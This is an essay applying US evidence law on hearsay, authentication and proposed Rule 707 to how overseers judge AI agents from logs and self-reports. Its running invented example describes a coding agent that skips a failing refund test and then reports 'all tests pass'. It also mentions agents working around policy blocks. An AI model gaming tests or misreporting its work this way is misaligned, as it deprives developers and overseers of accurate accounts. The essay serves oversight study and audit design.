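# Judging an AI agent by records it helped produce: what evidence law can teach overseers

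## What an agent's records are and how courts test records

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command shell, a browser, a database or an email account. Companies use agents to write software, process invoices and answer customers, and one run can contain hundreds of steps that nobody watches. The overseer is whoever must judge afterwards what the agent did. This can be a developer, an auditor, a safety team or a regulator, and is sometimes another model. Overseers mostly work from records, most of which come from the agent itself or from the software running it.

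Courts have faced a version of the overseer's problem for centuries, with witnesses who stand to gain from their own testimony and merchants who keep their own ledgers. Evidence law is the set of rules about what a court may consider and how the parties may test it. In US federal courts, these are the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975. Overseers don't have to follow these rules, but the rules are useful because lawyers have long argued in detail about what to believe when the only accounts of an event come from people who took part in it.

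### How a run leaves records

An agent runs in a loop. The harness, which is the software that runs the agent, sends the model text containing standing instructions, the task and a description of the available tools. The model returns text that may include a tool call, which names a tool and supplies arguments, such as a command for the shell. The model cannot execute anything itself. The harness reads the call, checks it against any applicable permissions, executes it, captures the output and adds that output to the text it sends the model next. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, which the harness passes to the user.

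So once the run has begun, the model learns about the outside world only through text that the harness supplies. If the harness cuts a long output short, or replaces the early part of a long run with a summary to save space, the model works from the shortened version. The harness is also the natural place to keep the log, the step-by-step record of the run, because every call and result passes through it.

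*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between recording that an action happened and keeping enough fields to reconstruct it. A log can have an entry for every action and still be nearly useless. One of the paper's examples is a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned. In another, the log shows an agent reading customer records and then sending an email, but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier email, that the agent rewrote the text and that a human approved the second attempt. Without those steps, a reviewer can't tell a clean run from one in which the agent worked its way around a block.

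Official expectations for logging are rising. In a report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the model's reasoning, including plans it rejected. They also point to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. A duty to have logs does not settle who writes them, which matters at least as much to an overseer deciding what to believe.

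### Sorting records by writer

Some records are the agent's own words, such as its closing message, the reasoning it writes between tool calls, comments in code and answers to later questions. A self-report is any statement by an agent about its own conduct, reasons or internal states. A summary is the agent's account of a whole run, written for someone who will not read the log. The harness writes the log. Outside systems, such as a build server (a machine that compiles and tests code after each change), a mail gateway or a bank, also make entries. Such an entry is an independent record if neither the agent nor its harness writes it or can alter it.

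Where a record is stored doesn't reliably show who wrote it. An agent's description of a code change may sit on an outside company's servers, but the agent composed it. A harness log usually contains the agent's reasoning word for word, which is good evidence that the model produced those words but no evidence that they are true. Overseers therefore have to identify who wrote each field of a record, taking the agent's permissions into account. An agent with administrator rights on the build server can write there too, and an agent with shell access to the machine that stores its log may be able to edit the log. Experiments on who writes agent logs bear on how much this matters.

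In *Agentic AI as Evidence*, Riper (2026) considers what a fraud investigator should do when the employee to interview turns out to be an AI agent. He thinks the investigator could in principle interview the agent, but mainly to find the underlying logs, prompts, tool calls and approvals, because the agent's answers may leave things out or include rationalizations made up afterward.

### The payment bug

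In an invented example, a web shop sometimes charges customers twice because a payment request times out and the shop sends it again. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent changes the payment code and runs the test suite, 240 small programs that each check one behavior. Only the test for refunds on a repeated payment fails. The agent makes two more edits, but the test still fails. It then adds a line to the test file that marks the test as skipped and runs the suite again. Finally, it sends the change to the code host (the service that stores the company's code and its history) and reports "all tests pass", leaving four records of its work.

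| Record | Writer | What it could show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closing message | Agent | That the agent gave the developer this account | Whether the account is true |
| Harness log | Harness | The order of events: failed test, two edits, skip, second test run | Anything the harness did not capture or cut short |
| Exit code of the test process | Build server | That the process ended with code 0 | Which tests ran |
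| Record of the change | Code host | The exact lines that changed, including the skip, and when they arrived | Whether the test failed beforehand, and why the agent skipped it |

When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code to the operating system, and by convention zero means success. Test programs commonly don't count a skipped test as a failure, so a run with 239 passes and one skip returns zero. The build server's record is accurate and independent of the agent, yet it agrees with a misleading message. An overseer who checked the message only against the exit code would trust it more without learning about the skipped test. The overseer could find the skip by reading the changed lines in the code host's record.

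Suppose the company also has a rule that nobody may disable a test without approval. Nian and colleagues give such rules three possible outcomes when an auditor applies them to a record: comply, violate, or undecidable. They prove that the outcome is undecidable if any field the rule needs is missing from every step that could bear on the rule. They concede that this result is not deep, but it limits what an auditor can conclude from a log. For example, an auditor cannot tell from ten thousand exit codes alone whether anyone disabled a test without approval. A count of skipped tests would help, but the log also needs a separate field for approval.

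### What the lawyers' terms mean

Relevance is a low standard. Under the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. All four records meet this standard, including the closing message, because an agent's account of its tests can change how probable a fact is even when it is far from proof.

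Admissibility is whether a court may consider a piece of evidence, and weight is how much the evidence counts once admitted. The judge rules on admissibility, while the fact-finder, which is a jury in many trials and the judge in others, decides weight. A judge may exclude even relevant evidence if its value is substantially outweighed by a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time. When ruling on admissibility, the judge must follow the rules on privilege, which protect confidences such as those between lawyer and client, but not the other evidence rules. For example, a judge may read hearsay to decide whether the jury may hear it.

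Hearsay is a statement that a person, called the declarant, made outside the current hearing and that a party offers as proof that what the statement asserts is true. The same statement can therefore be hearsay when offered for one purpose and not for another. The drafting committee's notes in *Article VIII. Hearsay* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013) give the example of a carmaker that ended a dealer's franchise and offered customers' letters of complaint as its reason. The letters were not hearsay, because what mattered was that customers had complained, whether or not the complaints were fair. Similarly, an agent's message "all tests pass" has the form of hearsay if it is offered to prove that the tests passed, but not if it is offered to prove what the developer had read before releasing the code. For that second purpose, it is about the best evidence there could be. An overseer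 studying how often agents misreport also needs the message as evidence of what the agent reported, whether or not the report was true.

The notes also exclude from hearsay what lawyers call verbal acts, which are words that do something in themselves, such as change the parties' legal rights. A tool call is similar, because a command that deletes a file is made of the agent's words but asserts nothing that could be true or false. A more basic obstacle to applying the rule to agents is that it defines a statement as a *person's* assertion.

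Federal courts exclude hearsay unless one of many exceptions applies. An order of the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) changed the rule slightly. Effective December 1, 2026, a witness's earlier inconsistent statement is not hearsay if the witness testifies and faces cross-examination about it. The previous rule also required the witness to have made the statement under penalty of perjury in a formal proceeding. The order left the definitions of "statement" and "hearsay" unchanged.

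Authenticating an item means producing enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party offering it claims it is. A developer could authenticate the harness log as the log of that run on that afternoon, but this would not show that any entry in it is true. The closing message could also be authentic and still be wrong.

Chain of custody is the documented history of who held an item and whether anyone could have changed it. Nian and colleagues grade the protection of digital logs on a four-step scale. At the lowest step, anyone can alter entries without trace. The second step is an append-only log, whose entries nobody can delete or reorder. The third is a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits show. The fourth uses digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that made it. The scale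 measures integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the recorded entries. It does not measure completeness, meaning that the log contains everything that happened, so even a signed log can omit events.

### Four ways for a statement to go wrong

Courts distrust statements made outside the courtroom because the speaker might be lying, might have misperceived the events or might remember them badly, and the listener might misunderstand the words or take them out of context. The U.S. Supreme Court listed these dangers in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a case about a drug courier's confession. Roth calls them insincerity, misperception, memory loss and ambiguity in *Machine Testimony* (Yale Law Journal, 2017). The committee that drafted the Federal Rules of Evidence preferred a list of three (perception, memory and narration) and regarded sincerity as an aspect of those. The list of four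 is more useful for agents, because the same false sentence can have any of four causes, and each needs a different fix.

With "all tests pass", insincerity would mean that the agent knew about the skipped test and wrote the message to hide it. Ambiguity would mean that it used "all tests" to mean all the tests that ran. Faulty memory is possible if the skip came early in a long run and the harness later replaced that part of the run with a summary that omitted it. Faulty perception is possible if the agent tried to remove the skip before the last test run, the edit failed, and the harness returned no error. Training the agent to be more honest would not fix the memory or perception case, because the fault in both lies in the harness.

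Roth argues that machines have dangers of their own. She says a machine has no dishonest character and does not lose its memory, but its programming, whether coded by humans or produced by machine learning, can make it output falsehoods by design. It can also give imprecise output or analyze an event wrongly. A language-model agent has the dangers of both human witnesses and machines. Readers take its sentences as testimony, and its training may be what causes a false one. Roth's point about memory also fits such an agent less well, because an agent that can no longer see the first half of its run is in much the same position as a witness who has forgotten.

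Courts address the four dangers by having witnesses testify under oath, in the presence of the fact-finder, and subject to cross-examination by the other side. The drafting committee thought the oath was perhaps less effective than it used to be. It reported a traditional belief that a witness's demeanor gives useful clues, and that lying is harder in front of the person the lie harms. Courts now rely mostly on cross-examination, which the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The committee described the faith in its power to expose errors as a "belief, or perhaps hope". An agent faces no penalty for perjury and has no demeanor to watch. An overseer can question it, but how reliable its answers are is a separate problem.

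The committee also saw that requiring all three safeguards would be absurd, since much untested evidence is better than much tested evidence. It considered admitting all hearsay, or letting judges weigh each item case by case with protections such as advance notice to the other side. The committee rejected case-by-case weighing because it would give judges too much discretion, make rulings hard to predict, complicate trial preparation and require different rules for civil and criminal cases. It settled on the traditional ban with exceptions, but recorded the criticism that this scheme "fails to screen good from bad hearsay realistically".

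### Why an overseer is not a court

Those objections are about running trials, and they matter much less elsewhere. US courts don't apply the evidence rules, except those on privilege, when they issue search warrants, decide on bail or pass sentence. An overseer deciding whether to reverse a code change or look more closely at a run is often in a position more like that of a judge considering a warrant application than that of a jury reaching a verdict.

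Oversight usually has no jury either. In court, one person can screen the evidence and others weigh it, and one defense of excluding untested statements is that jurors would overrate them. An overseer tends to do both jobs, and has already read the agent's closing message by the time they consider whether to ignore it.

The lack of an opponent is probably the greater loss. The federal rules rely on an opposing party to challenge evidence. A party must object in time if it wants to complain later about the admission of evidence, and when a business record otherwise qualifies for its exception, the opponent must show that it is untrustworthy. In the payment case nobody has that job. The developer wants the fix released and, according to the message, it is ready. An overseer that wants an opponent has to appoint one, such as a second model instructed to find what is wrong with the first one's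 account.

Overseers have one large advantage over courts, which must take the records that exist. They can redesign the record-keeping before anything happens. The shop could require its build server to report the number of skipped tests next to the exit code. This has to be done in advance because, as Nian and colleagues point out, later reconstruction cannot add a field that nobody captured. They describe Aegis, a system that intercepts a model's tool call before it runs, allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human, and writes a signed record of the decision. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, against one to thirty seconds for a typical model response, so delay is not a good reason to reject at least this kind of layer. It also matters who operates the layer. Bengio and colleagues want continuous monitoring to run independently of the agent instead of relying on the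 agent's own reports. Overseers can often repeat the event as well, which most courts cannot do with a disputed car crash. Anyone with access to the shop's code can delete the skip line and run the refund test again.

The last difference works against overseers. A verdict does little to change how the next witness testifies, but a developer may use an overseer's judgments to train the next version of the agent. If runs that end with "all tests pass" and an exit code of zero earn approval, training will favor whatever produces that pair, and skipping a test is easier than repairing it. The build server's independence doesn't prevent this, because an agent that can't forge the exit code can still act in ways that produce it. A way of reading records that works on one version of the agent could therefore fail on the next.

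### Four views of what to believe

There are four competing views of how to treat such records. They differ on whether a log or summary is trustworthy because it was produced routinely, whether an agent's admissions and explanations of itself should be believed, and whether questioning an agent can serve the purpose of cross-examination.

- The hearsay view holds that an agent's statement about its own conduct is an untested assertion, which an overseer should not accept as proof unless a recognized ground for trusting it applies.
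- The process view holds that the record is the output of a system, and that an overseer should believe it as far as someone has validated that system for the kind of fact in question.
- The custody view holds that whatever the agent or its harness writes is a claim, which an overseer should check against records that neither of them could write or alter.
- The free-weighing view holds that an overseer should exclude nothing and give each record the weight that its source, its circumstances and its fit with the other evidence justify.

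## The case for treating an agent's statements as hearsay

In a US federal court today, an agent's message "all tests pass" would not be hearsay, even if a party offered it to prove that the tests passed. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines a statement as "a person's oral assertion, written assertion, or nonverbal conduct", and courts have read "person" literally. Treating agents' statements as hearsay would therefore change the law. The case for that change starts with judges' reasons for leaving machines out of the definition, which fit laboratory instruments much better than agents.

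### How courts came to exempt machines

In *United States v. Washington* (2007), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a case about a blood test. Police had stopped Dwonne Washington for driving erratically, and he didn't respond to questions. Three technicians at a military laboratory ran his blood through a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates a mixture and measures what is in it, and the machine printed about 20 pages of data. The laboratory's director, who had not seen the blood or run any of the tests, testified from the printout that the blood contained alcohol and the drug PCP. Washington argued that the printout was a statement by the technicians and that he had a right to cross-examine them.

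Two of the three judges disagreed. No technician had looked at the blood and concluded that it contained PCP. In the witness box, the technicians could only have referred to the printout, which the director also had. If there was a statement, the machine had made it, and a machine is not a person. The majority accepted that machines can be wrong but treated this as a matter of authentication. The party relying on a result must show that the machine is reliable, that someone calibrated it correctly and that the blood in it was the defendant's. Nobody had contested these points at trial.

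The dissenting judge, Michael, thought the result was partly the technicians' statement. They calibrate the instrument, take a portion of the blood without contaminating it, watch the run, and review and sign the result. He would have exempted only output that a computer produces without any human assistance or input, such as the header on a fax. He also recalled a West Virginia laboratory scientist who falsified hundreds of forensic tests between 1979 and 1989. Michael cited earlier decisions that had treated breathalyzer results and computer printouts as hearsay. Those decisions fit Roth's complaint that courts have forced machine output into one existing category after another.

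In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit drew the line within a single image. Border Patrol officers had arrested the defendant at night near the Mexican border, and he testified that he was still on the Mexican side. The prosecution showed a Google Earth satellite image with a tack north of the border, labeled with GPS coordinates. One officer testified that these matched the coordinates she had recorded that night on a handheld device. The defense could cross-examine her about her own reading but not about the tack, because she hadn't made it and nobody testified about who or what had.

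The court held that the bare image, like a photograph, asserted nothing, but that the labeled tack asserted that the spot lay at those coordinates. A tack placed and labeled by hand would have been "classic hearsay", like an X on a paper map with the words "hidden treasure". A tack placed by the program after someone typed in the coordinates was not hearsay, because the program had calculated its position. To find out which had happened, the judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves and got an identical tack. They joined five other appeals courts in holding that machine statements aren't hearsay. Like the majority in *Washington*, they treated the program's reliability as a question of authentication, which the defense had not raised.

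Under this distinction, an agent's closing message counts as program output, since no person composed it. But the court worried that a user who placed a tack by hand could label it wrongly and so misstate the location, and an agent can do much the same. Google Earth derives a tack's position from the coordinates by a fixed procedure, but in the payment case the agent wrote its sentence after the tests had run, and nothing in the harness tied that sentence to the result. The agent could have written "all tests pass" after 240 passes, after 239 passes and a skip, or without running anything. The judges' check wouldn't help, because a second run of the same agent might produce the same sentence whether or not it was true.

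In a footnote, the *Washington* majority distinguished the chromatograph from a typewriter or telephone, which only transmits what its operator asserts. A harness that copies an agent's message into a log likewise only transmits it. If a junior developer had typed the message, the logged copy would be hearsay when used to prove that the tests passed, but Rule 801 does not apply when a model typed it.

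England's hearsay rule for criminal trials has the same limit, because the Criminal Justice Act 2003 defines a statement as a representation made by a person. HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) introduces an article that applies the Act's hearsay rule to chatbots' opinions. The Act partly addresses Michael's concern about input. If the accuracy of a machine's output depends on information from a person, the output is inadmissible unless someone proves that information accurate. But this safeguard also refers to a person, so it would not obviously cover a test result that depends on a file an agent has edited.

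### Bellin's proposal

Jeffrey Bellin, a professor at Vanderbilt Law School, wants to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The abstract of his article, forthcoming in the *Harvard Law Review*, appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He thinks the existing rules can handle most AI evidence, since expert witnesses must show that their tools are reliable and courts already have ways to catch forgeries. But he sees no rule that squarely prevents an ordinary witness, such as a police officer, from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it. If a colleague had told the officer the same thing, the officer generally could not repeat it in court.

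The strongest argument for treating an agent's statements as hearsay is that hearsay law already deals with sources whose inner workings a court can't readily inspect. Bellin calls people "the most complex machines of all". A court can't look inside a person to see how he formed a belief, so it asks him to testify or, failing that, looks for a recognized reason to trust what he said. A language model is similarly hard to inspect, and it too can make assertions in ordinary sentences about almost anything. It would be odd for the law to be stricter with a colleague's opinion than with a chatbot's. Bellin would still admit some AI statements, and he expects the existing hearsay framework to be surprisingly good at separating the AI evidence that courts should admit from the rest.

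The proposal would mainly shift a burden from the auditor to the developer. At present, a developer can tell an auditor that the agent confirmed the tests, and the auditor has to find something wrong with that claim. If the agent's statements were treated as hearsay, the developer would have to give a reason to believe the agent other than the agent's own statement.

This also matters when an agent's statement is repeated in other documents. The statement may go into a release note, and from there into a compliance report that a manager signs. Each copy looks more like a human finding than the last. Under the federal rules, when one hearsay statement contains another, each layer needs its own exception. The manager's signature may be good evidence that the release note contained the statement, but it isn't evidence that the claim about the tests is true.

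*Murder on the Hearsay Trail* (Bellin, 2024) defended the present definition of hearsay as the simplest of the alternatives and the one with the best results. Adding AI would make the definition less simple, because someone must decide which machines count. A definition that covered every computer would also cover chromatograph readings and fax headers.

Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, drew a better line at the May 2026 meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules. She distinguished software that makes a mirror copy of a phone from an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers relationships in the copied data. In agent records, this distinction would separate the harness's word-for-word copy of a command from the agent's account of what the command achieved. Some cases would remain hard, such as a harness that uses a second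 model to shorten its own log.

### The four dangers in an agent

The proposal makes sense only if agents' statements can go wrong in the ways the hearsay rule guards against: ambiguity, faulty memory, faulty perception and insincerity. A post from Pace Haub Law doubts this, arguing that AI systems lack perception and intent, and that nobody can challenge the memory or bias of a machine that runs on an algorithm. This description fits a chromatograph, which has no past events to recall and no motive to deceive, and it partly fits a chatbot answering from its training. It fits an agent less well, because an agent reports on events it took part in during a run.

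Ambiguity applies literally to an agent's statements, because a reader can take words in more than one way no matter what produced them. If the agent had written "refunds are handled", the developer wouldn't have known whether it had changed the refund code, found that the code needed no change, or moved the problem somewhere else.

The hearsay concern about faulty memory applies to an agent by close analogy. A harness that drops the early part of a run to save space does so at a definite step, which it can record, whereas nobody can say exactly when a person forgot something. An overseer who wonders whether the agent had lost track of the skipped test can check whether the skip was still in the text the model received when it wrote its closing message. If it was, the overseer can rule out this kind of forgetting.

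The concern about perception also applies to agents by analogy. Lawyers ask a witness how dark it was and how far away she stood. An overseer can check what the harness returned to the agent, including whether it passed on the whole test output or only the last fifty lines. If the model had the full output and still described it wrongly, the fault lies in how it processed the text. With a complete log, an overseer can read exactly what the agent received, while a court can almost never see exactly what a witness saw. So the hearsay view identifies a real danger in memory and perception, but overseers often have a better remedy than refusing to consider the statement.

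Insincerity is the hardest of the four hearsay dangers to apply to an AI agent. Lying means asserting something one believes to be false, intending that someone else believe it, and whether language models have such beliefs and intentions is disputed. The motives that courts ordinarily look for in a lying witness, such as a grudge, a bribe or fear of prison, don't apply to them.

However that dispute is resolved, the hearsay view requires only that training could have made an agent's statements false in a pattern that favors approval. A witness whom nobody has bribed could still learn, over thousands of conversations, which answer makes the questions stop. His evidence would be no safer than a liar's, and he might be harder to catch because he wouldn't need to keep a story straight.

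### The objection from cross-examination

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered using the hearsay rule for AI evidence but thought it probably didn't apply, because the solution to hearsay is cross-examination and an AI process can't be cross-examined. The Seventh Circuit had made the same point about a simpler machine in *United States v. Moon* (2008), asking "how could one cross-examine a gas chromatograph?" The Committee regards AI output as closer to expert opinion and is still studying a proposed Rule 707 along those lines.

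The objection is practical as well as definitional, because much of the value of the hearsay rule comes from the pressure it puts on the parties. When a court refuses a secondhand account, it gives them a reason to bring in the person who was there, and everyone learns more. If the source is a machine, there is no such person, so the rule would exclude evidence without bringing in anything better.

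Hearsay law has never been limited to people who could come to court. A dead man's letter is hearsay when a party offers it to prove what it asserts, and courts exclude it unless it fits an exception, because nobody can cross-examine him. If statements were exempt from the rule because they couldn't be tested, the sources that are hardest to test would get in most easily. Roth's *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* groups machine output with absent declarants and animals, as sources whose flaws cross-examination can't expose and which courts don't scrutinize enough.

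The Committee's own draft partly supports this reply. In its note on Rule 707, the Committee concedes that "the inability to cross-examine is a concern" and suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. It also suggests that an opponent might attack an AI conclusion by showing that the system had produced inconsistent ones before. The Committee compares this to Rule 806, which lets a party attack the credibility of a hearsay declarant who never testifies, so it found its substitute for cross-examination in hearsay law.

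The reply answers the objection as the Committee states it. But courts only occasionally face the problem of the dead letter-writer, whereas this rule would initially exclude every statement an agent makes, so nearly every decision to admit one would depend on the exceptions. A court that excludes a letter usually has other witnesses, while an overseer may have little besides the agent's own account of why it did something.

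Overseers can reduce this drawback by adopting a milder version of the rule, in which they use the agent's statement to decide where to look but don't count it as proof. If an agent reports that all tests pass, for example, they would check the test results before releasing the payment code. An agent, unlike a chromatograph, will also answer questions, so it is less obvious that it can't be cross-examined, though its answers may not be reliable.

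### Exceptions that assume a human mind

Hearsay exceptions are useful here only if they make sense for agents, and several of the best known rest on beliefs about human psychology. An excited utterance is a statement about a startling event, made while the speaker is still under the stress of it. Courts admit it on the theory that a person in shock has little chance to make something up. They admit dying declarations because people who believe they are about to die supposedly have no reason to lie. As Pace Haub Law points out, AI systems don't get startled, and dying declarations raise the same problem. Telling a model that its session is about to end gives no comparable reason to expect it to tell the truth.

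Applying these exceptions mechanically would do harm. Suppose an agent writes, "Oh no, I've deleted the wrong table!" This looks like an excited utterance, but a model that has learned from human writing can produce alarmed wording without being in any state that would prevent it from making the statement up. The agent may well have deleted the table, and the overseer should certainly check, but the alarmed wording is no extra reason to believe the statement.

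Other exceptions look more useful if we ask which danger each one controls. A present sense impression is a description of an event given during it or immediately afterward. One traditional reason for admitting it is that the speaker's memory has had no time to fade. This reason carries over to agents, since a note written straight after a test run, with the output still in the agent's working text, is safer than a closing message two hundred steps later. The other traditional reason, that the speaker has had no time to invent anything, does not carry over, because a model can produce a false sentence as quickly as a true one. Pace Haub Law groups this exception with dying declarations as wholly dependent on the speaker's mental state, which seems too pessimistic.

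Courts also trust statements that patients make to get medical treatment, because a patient who misdescribes the symptoms may get the wrong treatment. The closest equivalent in an agent's run is a note the agent writes for its own later use, such as a list of the files it has already changed. A false entry would spoil the agent's own work, so overseers have some reason to trust the list more than a message the agent writes to win approval. That reason weakens if developers start grading the agent on its notes.

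The hearsay exception for business records rests on their being made routinely, and the one for statements against interest rests on the harm the statement could do to the speaker's own interests. Whether either reason applies to agents needs a separate argument. Rule 807, a catch-all, admits hearsay that no listed exception covers, on two main conditions. The circumstances and any corroborating evidence must give sufficient guarantees that the statement is trustworthy, and the statement must be better evidence on the point than anything else the party could get with reasonable effort.

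Most agent statements would probably fall under Rule 807, which makes Bellin's proposal somewhat less useful, because a sensible overseer would consider the circumstances and the corroboration anyway, without calling anything hearsay. The rule's requirement that a statement be better evidence than anything else reasonably available is more valuable. However trustworthy the agent's message seems, it fails that requirement if the overseer could easily have opened the test report, as the overseer could in the payment case.

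### The payment bug under the hearsay view

Under Rule 801 as it stands, none of the four records in the payment case is hearsay. If the definition covered AI statements, with a line like the one Owens suggested, whether a record was hearsay would depend on which part of it the overseer was using.

| Part of the record | Hearsay under a wider rule? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing message, "all tests pass" | Yes, as proof that the tests passed | The agent composed it |
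| Commands and outputs in the harness log | No | The harness copies them word for word |
| The agent's reasoning in the same log | Yes, as proof of the events it describes | The agent composed it |
| Exit code from the build server | No | A fixed procedure produces it |
| Changed lines at the code host | No | They are instructions to a computer |
| The agent's description of the change, at the code host | Yes, as proof of what the change does | The agent composed it |

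An overseer who treated the agent's statements as hearsay would set aside what the agent wrote and examine the remaining records. The harness log and the changed lines would still show the skipped test. Without the agent's message beside it, the exit code would also look less like confirmation, and the overseer would have to ask what the test program counts as success.

The skip itself is also evidence. The drafters of the federal rules left conduct that was not meant to assert anything out of the definition of hearsay, because they thought the usual dangers were minimal in such cases. By the same reasoning, an overseer can infer from the skip that the refund test was an obstacle for the agent, whatever the agent wrote about it. If the agent had attached an explanation, such as "fails at random, unrelated to this change", the skip would still be a command, but the explanation would be an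 assertion. The overseer would need other grounds for believing it, such as the results of running the refund test twenty times on the old code and twenty times on the new.

The hearsay view is weakest on the exit code, which it admits even though the exit code does much to make the false message believable. The build server worked correctly, as the chromatograph in *Washington* presumably did, but the agent had changed what went into the server. Michael's dissent has more force here than it had in 2007, because nobody suggested that the three technicians cared how Washington's test came out, whereas this agent both prepared the test and reported success. Widening the definition of hearsay would not solve this, since the exit code contains no statement by the agent. The majority's passage on authentication is more useful, because the overseer has to ask whether the tests that ran were the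 ones the company meant to run, just as the court would ask whether the blood in the machine was the defendant's.

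## The case for judging the process that produced the record

Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can authenticate an item by describing the process or system that made it and showing that it "produces an accurate result". X-rays are a standard example. Nobody saw the broken bone, so someone who knows the machine explains how it makes an image. The process view likewise treats an agent's records as the output of a system that is right some measurable share of the time. An overseer who takes this view doesn't have to decide whether an agent is a person or whether it can lie.

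### What a party must prove

Rule 901 sets a low bar, and since 2017 Rule 902(13) has let a party clear it with a certificate from a qualified person instead of a live witness. The drafters had routine facts in mind, such as an operating system's automatic record that someone plugged in a particular USB drive. (Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of data that a digital fingerprint verifies.)

Rule 702, on expert witnesses, demands more. Suppose the double charges in the payment case led to a lawsuit, and an engineer wanted to testify about their cause. The judge would have to find it more likely than not that her testimony met four requirements:

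- It will help the fact-finder understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- It rests on sufficient facts or data, such as complete payment records for the period.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- It reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have also asked whether anyone has tested the expert's method and how often it goes wrong.

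In a draft note from May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules says that machine output that passes Rule 702 automatically passes Rule 901(b)(9), but output that passes Rule 901(b)(9) can still fail Rule 702. It adds that a certificate under Rule 902(13) doesn't stop the other side from objecting that the information is unreliable. So if the company behind a harness certified that a log came from its software, the other side could still dispute whether the software captures every command.

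*Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance Co.* (2007) shows what a full foundation for computer output looks like. The parties were in a Maryland federal court over an arbitrator's award for a yacht struck by lightning, and both attached emails to their motions without authenticating them. Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm denied both motions and wrote about a hundred pages on how to get electronic evidence admitted. For computer records, he drew on *In re Vinhnee* (2005). In that case, American Express's witness couldn't say enough about the computers that held the account records, so the company lost even though the cardholder never appeared for trial.

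The court in *Vinhnee* used an eleven-step checklist by the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried. Most of the steps are mundane, such as showing that the business uses a reliable computer and keeps it in good repair, that the witness followed the proper procedure to get the printout, and that the witness can explain any strange symbols on it. The most important step here is showing that the procedure for entering data has built-in safeguards to catch errors. The court wanted details about those safeguards, including who could get into the database and the program, whether the system logged changes, and how the company audited it. Grimm acknowledged that many judges ask for far less, but advised lawyers to prepare for the strict ones.

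Few judges seem to have taken up the subject since. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, looked for federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule and found nineteen. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two of them. Thirteen of the nineteen also mentioned the simpler route of calling a witness who knows what the item is. The count is a poor measure of everyday practice, since judges don't write opinions on whether a record is genuine when the lawyers agree that it is. But the cases show judges mixing up the two standards. In one about screenshots of a roof, the court followed the Ninth Circuit's view that a party must establish Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy", which is much more than showing that the pictures came from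 Google Earth.

Imwinkelried wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because it validates a system, while every other example in Rule 901(b) authenticates an item. The Committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, agreed that the reliability requirement was in the wrong place, but he worried about losing a simple way to authenticate readings from machines such as electric scales. None of the essay's cases involved scales, and nearly all involved phones, computers, GPS or similar electronics.

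### Witnesses and processes

Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn set out the broader theory behind this view in *Beyond the Witness* (2019). They argue that evidence law developed around witnesses who came to court to describe what they saw, so its main tools are the oath, personal knowledge and cross-examination. Much modern proof comes from processes that work in roughly the same way each time, such as bookkeeping systems, cameras and laboratory instruments. Questioning the person who operated such a process tells a court little about whether it works. Cheng and Nunn think the opposing party would do better with access to the process and a chance to test it.

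Questioning the three technicians in *Washington* might have exposed carelessness or fraud, but having the laboratory measure samples with known contents would have revealed much more about the instrument.

Andrea Roth replied to Cheng and Nunn in *Beyond Cross-Examination* (2019) that the distinction between person and process may be false. Supporting examples are easy to find. An eyewitness who picks a suspect from a lineup is a person giving testimony, but psychologists can measure how often a particular lineup procedure leads witnesses to pick an innocent person. A laboratory process depends on people to choose what to measure and when to discard a result.

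An agent is an even clearer example. It writes sentences about events it took part in, as a witness does, but unlike a witness, it is software that a company can run a thousand times from the same starting point. Roth's point doesn't defeat the process view and partly supports it, because an overseer can measure how reliable an agent's statements are without first showing that they aren't testimony. But it is a reason not to assume that agents share the features that make instruments easy to validate, above all doing the same thing each time.

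### The attempt to write Rule 707

The Committee has been trying since October 2023 to turn the process view into a rule for AI. It set hearsay aside because an AI process can't be cross-examined. Like Bellin, it then focused on a gap in Rule 702, which may not apply when a non-expert presents an AI tool's answer.

The Committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a two-sentence draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft would require "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same testimony from a person would have to meet them. It would exempt "simple scientific instruments".

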